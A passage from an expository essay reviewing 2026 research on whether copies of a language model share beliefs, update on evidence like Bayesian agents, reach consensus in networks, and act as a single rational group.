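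Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, and most of these worded equivalent choices differently. In one version, the model should screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 10%. In another, missing a case costs nine times as much as a false alarm. In a third, a bet gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Anyone who maximizes expected points or minimizes expected cost will act in all three when the chance of disease is above $1/(9+1)$, or 10%.

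Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model has a degree of belief $z$ about each case, and that its chance of acting rises with $z$:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0.$$

Each question has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but all 16 questions about a case share the same $z$. The researchers inferred $z$ from the model's statements about likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the statements. They scored the predictions by how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

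For the best models, the probability a model gave when asked had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision, a difference that mostly disappeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. So a strong model seems to have something like a belief about each case, at least in decisions that depend on one yes-or-no fact.

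But current models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning varies at random from one run to the next. To measure the effect of this variation, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases in each setting and had two of the nine models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times with a request for a probability, which gave $30 \times 5 \times 5 = 750$ answers per model in each setting. About half of the variation among a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning.

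If the analogy held, all 25 answers about a patient would be identical, because every instance read the same file and the reasoning adds no facts about the patient. But the instances have to work out the consequences of their information, which Aumann's agents see all at once, and they reach different answers. The figure of one-half doesn't measure how far apart those answers are, since it would be the same if they ranged from 19% to 21% or from 5% to 60%.

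A further experiment measured how well one instance's beliefs predict another's. The models reasoned about each case 20 times and answered all 16 questions each time. Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief from one instance's answers and used it to predict the answers of an instance that had reasoned separately about the same case. These predictions typically beat chance, but predictions were generally better, sometimes by a wide margin, when the belief was inferred from answers that followed the same reasoning as the answers being predicted. Shared weights therefore make instances' beliefs similar but not identical.

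When two instances disagree after reading the same file, the difference comes from their reasoning, and averaging their probabilities is a sensible way to reduce the noise. The average can be wrong if they have read different evidence, like the two people who each saw one toss of Aumann's coin. A group that sees only the reported probabilities can't tell whether the instances read the same evidence.

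### Updating on new text

Several research groups have tried to describe language models as approximate Bayesian learners whose prior lies hidden in their weights. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) discusses a test of this idea that Fabian Falck and colleagues published in 2024. A Bayesian's probability may rise or fall with new evidence, but she can't expect it to move in a particular direction. In Aumann's coin example, someone who has seen one head puts the chance of another at 2/3. A second head would raise this to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so the value she expects to have after the toss is

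$$\tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac23.$$

A language model can generate the next toss, add it to its context and predict again. Its predictions should then stay the same on average. Falck and colleagues found in controlled experiments that the models of the time violated this condition.

More recent models have not clearly done better. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, examined whether models' probabilities fit together and whether they match the correct answer after new evidence, and found that the models generally violate Bayes' rule. Further training can help. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), the beliefs of two fine-tuned models did not depend on the order of the evidence, so two instances that read the same documents in a different order should agree. The match with Bayes'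 rule was still loose. The change in belief that researchers decoded from one model's internal activity had a correlation of 0.59 with the correct change.

Two instances that report the same probability may still update differently on the same new evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a belief predicts from how firmly the model holds it. Someone who starts out thinking all biases of a coin are equally likely will predict heads with probability 1/2 after seeing one head in two tosses, and also after seeing twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the first prediction to 60% but the second only to 51%.

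Li and colleagues measured firmness by the number of new observations that a belief is worth. They gave a model evidence with a proportion $\pi$ of heads, added $m$ new tosses with a proportion $\kappa$ of heads, and fitted the model's final estimate to

$$p = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa.$$

The weight of the old belief is $w = ma/S$. For a Bayesian this equals the number of old tosses, so 64 tosses should have a weight of 64, whether the model reads them one by one or reads a summary such as "32 heads and 32 tails". They tested nine models whose weights are public, and asked each for an estimate without letting it reason first. These are the weights that four of the models gave to the 64 tosses:

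| Model | Full record, asked about the next 100 tosses | Summary, same question | Full record, asked about the next toss | Summary, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Suppose one instance of Qwen3-32B has read the full record and another has read the summary, and both put the chance of heads at 50%. Both then see 16 more tosses, 12 of them heads. Observers with the weights in the first two columns would move to 60% and 53%, while the correct figure is 55%. The two instances had the same evidence throughout, but comparing their opinions before the new tosses would not have revealed any difference. Developers often replace a long record with a summary to save space in an agent's context, so instances in one system can easily differ in this way.

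Model size made no consistent difference. Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the answer afresh each time from the text they re-read, rather than keeping a count of their evidence. Results from three of the models support this explanation. When these models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. The 64 tosses were then worth between 58 and 67 in either form.

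Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the summary and the record a weight near 64. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Some current models can therefore update almost correctly on a problem with an obvious method. Reasoning helps on such a problem because every instance that counts correctly gets the same total. A patient's file has no such total, and Smolin and Wilder found that reasoning about it leads instances to different answers.

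A context also contains instructions, which have no counterpart in Aumann's model. Li and colleagues told some instances to assume a particular chance of heads, then showed them tosses that contradicted it. Four models revised the assumed figure when asked about the next toss, but none did when asked about the next hundred. Instances with different instructions can thus disagree even with the same evidence, and more evidence may not resolve the disagreement.

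### Copies of one model that confer

Instances could still reach a shared belief by talking. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, ran discussions among 20 networked instances of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. They assigned each instance a starting opinion (for, against or neutral) on a topic such as bitcoin or veganism. In each of 80 rounds, every instance read its neighbors' latest messages and its own, then wrote a new one. A separate model scored the opinions, and the experimenters put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

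They compared the results with a model of Morris DeGroot's from 1974, in which agents repeatedly average one another's opinions. If $\mu_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s opinion in round $t$ and $a_{\ell k}$ is the weight it gives agent $\ell$, then

$$\mu_{k,t} = \sum_\ell a_{\ell k}\,\mu_{\ell,t-1}.$$

In a connected network, the agents' opinions converge to a weighted average of their starting opinions, known as a linear pool. Agents with a more central position in the network have more weight.

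The instances usually came close to agreement. In discussions of bitcoin, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. But they did not converge on the weighted average, whose typical error was 0.32. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the weighted average predicted the right category 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. The topic mattered more than the starting opinions. Groups that began mostly in favor of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups that began mostly against it tended to stay against it. Discussions of veganism drifted toward support.

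DeGroot's averaging model did closely predict how quickly the instances' disagreement shrank. In the model, disagreement halves in about $\ln 2 / (-\ln|\lambda_2|)$ rounds, where $|\lambda_2|$ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for better-connected networks. If it is 0.8, disagreement halves in about three rounds.

The drift is some evidence for a shared prior. An assigned opinion contains no information about bitcoin, so instances that talked for long enough might well return to the view their common training favors. The experiment doesn't show that they can combine private evidence, because none of them had any. Several of the topics also concern values as much as facts.

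Roles seem to have little effect on what copies of a model finally agree on. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language*, connected 48 instances of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and asked them whether particular drugs treat particular diseases. In each of ten rounds, an instance saw how many of its neighbors agreed, disagreed or were unsure. When all the instances had the same role, they necessarily began in complete agreement, because they received the same message and the researchers read their beliefs from the model's next-word probabilities, with no reasoning that could vary.

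When the instances had random roles, such as mathematician or clinical physician, their beliefs changed roughly twice as much in each round but often changed back. Even with these roles, the instances fully agreed at the start of 65% of the runs, and the roles had no statistically significant effect on how much agreement changed by the end.

Copies can also persuade each other without evidence. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) gave small models claims such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston" and told them how many of their ten peers accepted each claim. Qwen2.5-3B's probability of accepting a claim stayed low until enough peers had endorsed it, then rose steeply. For a plausible claim, three expert peers were enough to raise the probability to one-half, but more than nine unreliable peers were needed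 to do the same.

A Bayesian would first ask where the endorsements came from. If ten copies of one model have read the same weather report, their agreement is little more evidence than one copy's opinion. An instance that counts them as ten independent sources will become too confident, and other instances will then count its endorsement too.

Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated this process in networks of 30 instances. They gradually increased the number of instances that never gave up the claim, until the whole network accepted it. When they then reduced that number to zero, the network still accepted the claim. For claims of middling plausibility, identical starting conditions sometimes led to nearly universal acceptance and sometimes to very little. The group's belief thus depended on its history as well as its evidence, so an outsider could not predict it from the evidence alone. A second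 small model, Mistral-7B, gave similar results, but it is uncertain whether larger models would.

### What the messages leave out

Exchanging beliefs can fail even if no instance tries to mislead the others. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model put this number into words when the agent sent a message. When the agent received a message, the model turned the words back into a number, and a fixed formula close to Bayes' rule updated the agent's belief.

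The translation was quite accurate. For all four models they tested, the correlation between what a speaker believed and what listeners understood was between 0.94 and 0.97. Yet small errors in one direction added up. Groups of 20 easily persuaded agents, whose beliefs averaged 0.50 at the start, reached these positions:

| Model that wrote and read the messages | Final consensus |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
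| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

The question was about a fictional policy so that the models would have no strong opinion of their own. If the beliefs had been inside the models, an observer might have mistaken the last two results for a real change of mind. Common priors would not prevent this error, because Aumann's theorem also assumes that agents are certain what each other's announcements mean.

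An agent may also compute something that it does not state. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. After a model had answered Madrid, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. Ni and Zou then looked for traces of the middle step, "Spain", in the network's internal activity. Their score is the rate at which "Spain" ranked among the hundred words most strongly represented there, minus the rate for an unrelated country.

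They repeated the experiment with the model's own first answer hidden from it. The scores in this table are for agents that switched to their peers' answer:

| Model | Switched, own answer visible | Score | Switched, own answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

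An agent that says "Rome" may therefore still be working out that the church is in Spain. Ni and Zou call Spain a represented premise, not a belief, and their further tests support this caution. When they strengthened the trace of the original country, the first answer returned in up to 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened the trace of an unrelated country. Strengthening the original country's trace had no such effect in the other two models.

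Because scripted peers are not instances of the model, Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely. Only Llama had enough agents to analyze that had given up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one. The score for these 29 agents was 0.20. Counting such agents as persuaded would overestimate how much the group agrees. After the first round of debate, however, a vote on the agents' stated answers was at least as accurate as a vote on their hidden ones in every model.

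### Groups of different models

The studies above mostly concern copies of a single model, but Savcisens and colleagues also mixed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 14 specialist models trained further on subjects such as medicine, chemistry and computer security. At the start, only about 70% of the agents, on average, gave the most common answer. Conversation increased this share by 17 to 19 percentage points, much more than in the groups of copies, but the mixed groups still ended with less agreement than copies with random roles. Giving specialists a role that matched their training made no detectable difference.

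All 15 models belong to the Llama 3 family and have the same number of weights, so a common ancestor is not enough to make models share beliefs. One could treat the further training as private information added to a common prior. But unlike Carla, who could tell Ben about her test hole, a specialist can't easily describe to the others what its training contained. The agents in this experiment also had no opportunity to do so, because they saw only one another's verdicts and roles.

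### Goals and roles

Instances that share beliefs may still want different things. Savcisens and colleagues tested how roles affect beliefs about medicine, not goals. Smolin and Wilder's experiment gives some indirect evidence about goals, because it varied the costs the model was told to consider. Suppose two instances both put a patient's chance of kidney disease at 10%. One is told that a missed case costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, and the other is told that it costs twice as much. The first should screen anyone whose chance is above 5%, and the second only those above 33%. GPT-5.6 Terra's choices came close to the thresholds implied by its instructions, so its instances would usually make opposite decisions about this patient.

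For choices like these, the goal that an instance acts on depends on its context as well as its weights. These were single decisions with explicit costs, so they don't show whether instances with different roles would keep to different goals over a long task or fall back on aims from training. A developer who wants several instances to act as one maximizer can give them all the same objective. The exception for members with a shared goal then applies, and the instances can average their beliefs without overruling a preference they all share. If one instance's role is to cut costs and another's is to find every case, they differ in their goals as well as in their reasoning about the facts, and such groups generally can't act as one maximizer without overruling a shared preference.

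A shared objective does not guarantee coordination either. Suppose two instances get 10 points if both choose plan A, 6 if both choose plan B and nothing if they choose differently. If each expects the other to choose B, B is the best choice for both, though a single agent choosing for the pair would pick A. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) analyzes pairs of agents with the same utility function and suggests that one can treat the pair as a single agent if each agent chooses as though it were moving first and correctly predicts how the other will respond. Agents that only choose the best response to each other's choice can both keep choosing B.

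### Testing the choices of a group

An observer could test instances' joint choices directly, without first establishing what the instances believe or want. Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind on single models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests models on four axioms of expected utility, including completeness and transitivity. Others have used revealed preference, which infers preferences from choices, as economists do with households' purchases. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results change with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, so they are not evidence that a model has a stable utility function. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes ways to measure a model's departures from the axioms and reduce them by training, but warns that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have arbitrary beliefs and goals.

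There seems to be no published test of whether the joint choices of a multi-agent system satisfy the axioms. The closest is *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), which includes tests of "collective rationality". In some of them, agents built from the same model play games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The agents are scored by how close their payoffs come to the maximum. The benchmark also measures how accurately groups answer questions after a vote or a debate. A group can do well on both measures and still violate independence. For example, a couple with a veto rule might violate it even if they always found the most rewarding trip that both would accept.

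A simple test could use the example of the vacationing couple. An experimenter could give two instances of one model the spouses' utilities and let them decide together by whatever procedure their developer intends to use. The experimenter would offer them each trip separately, then a coin toss between the two trips, and would repeat the offers many times because instances reason differently each time. If the pair usually stayed home when offered either trip but usually accepted the toss, it would not be a single expected-utility maximizer, even if each instance chose consistently on its own.
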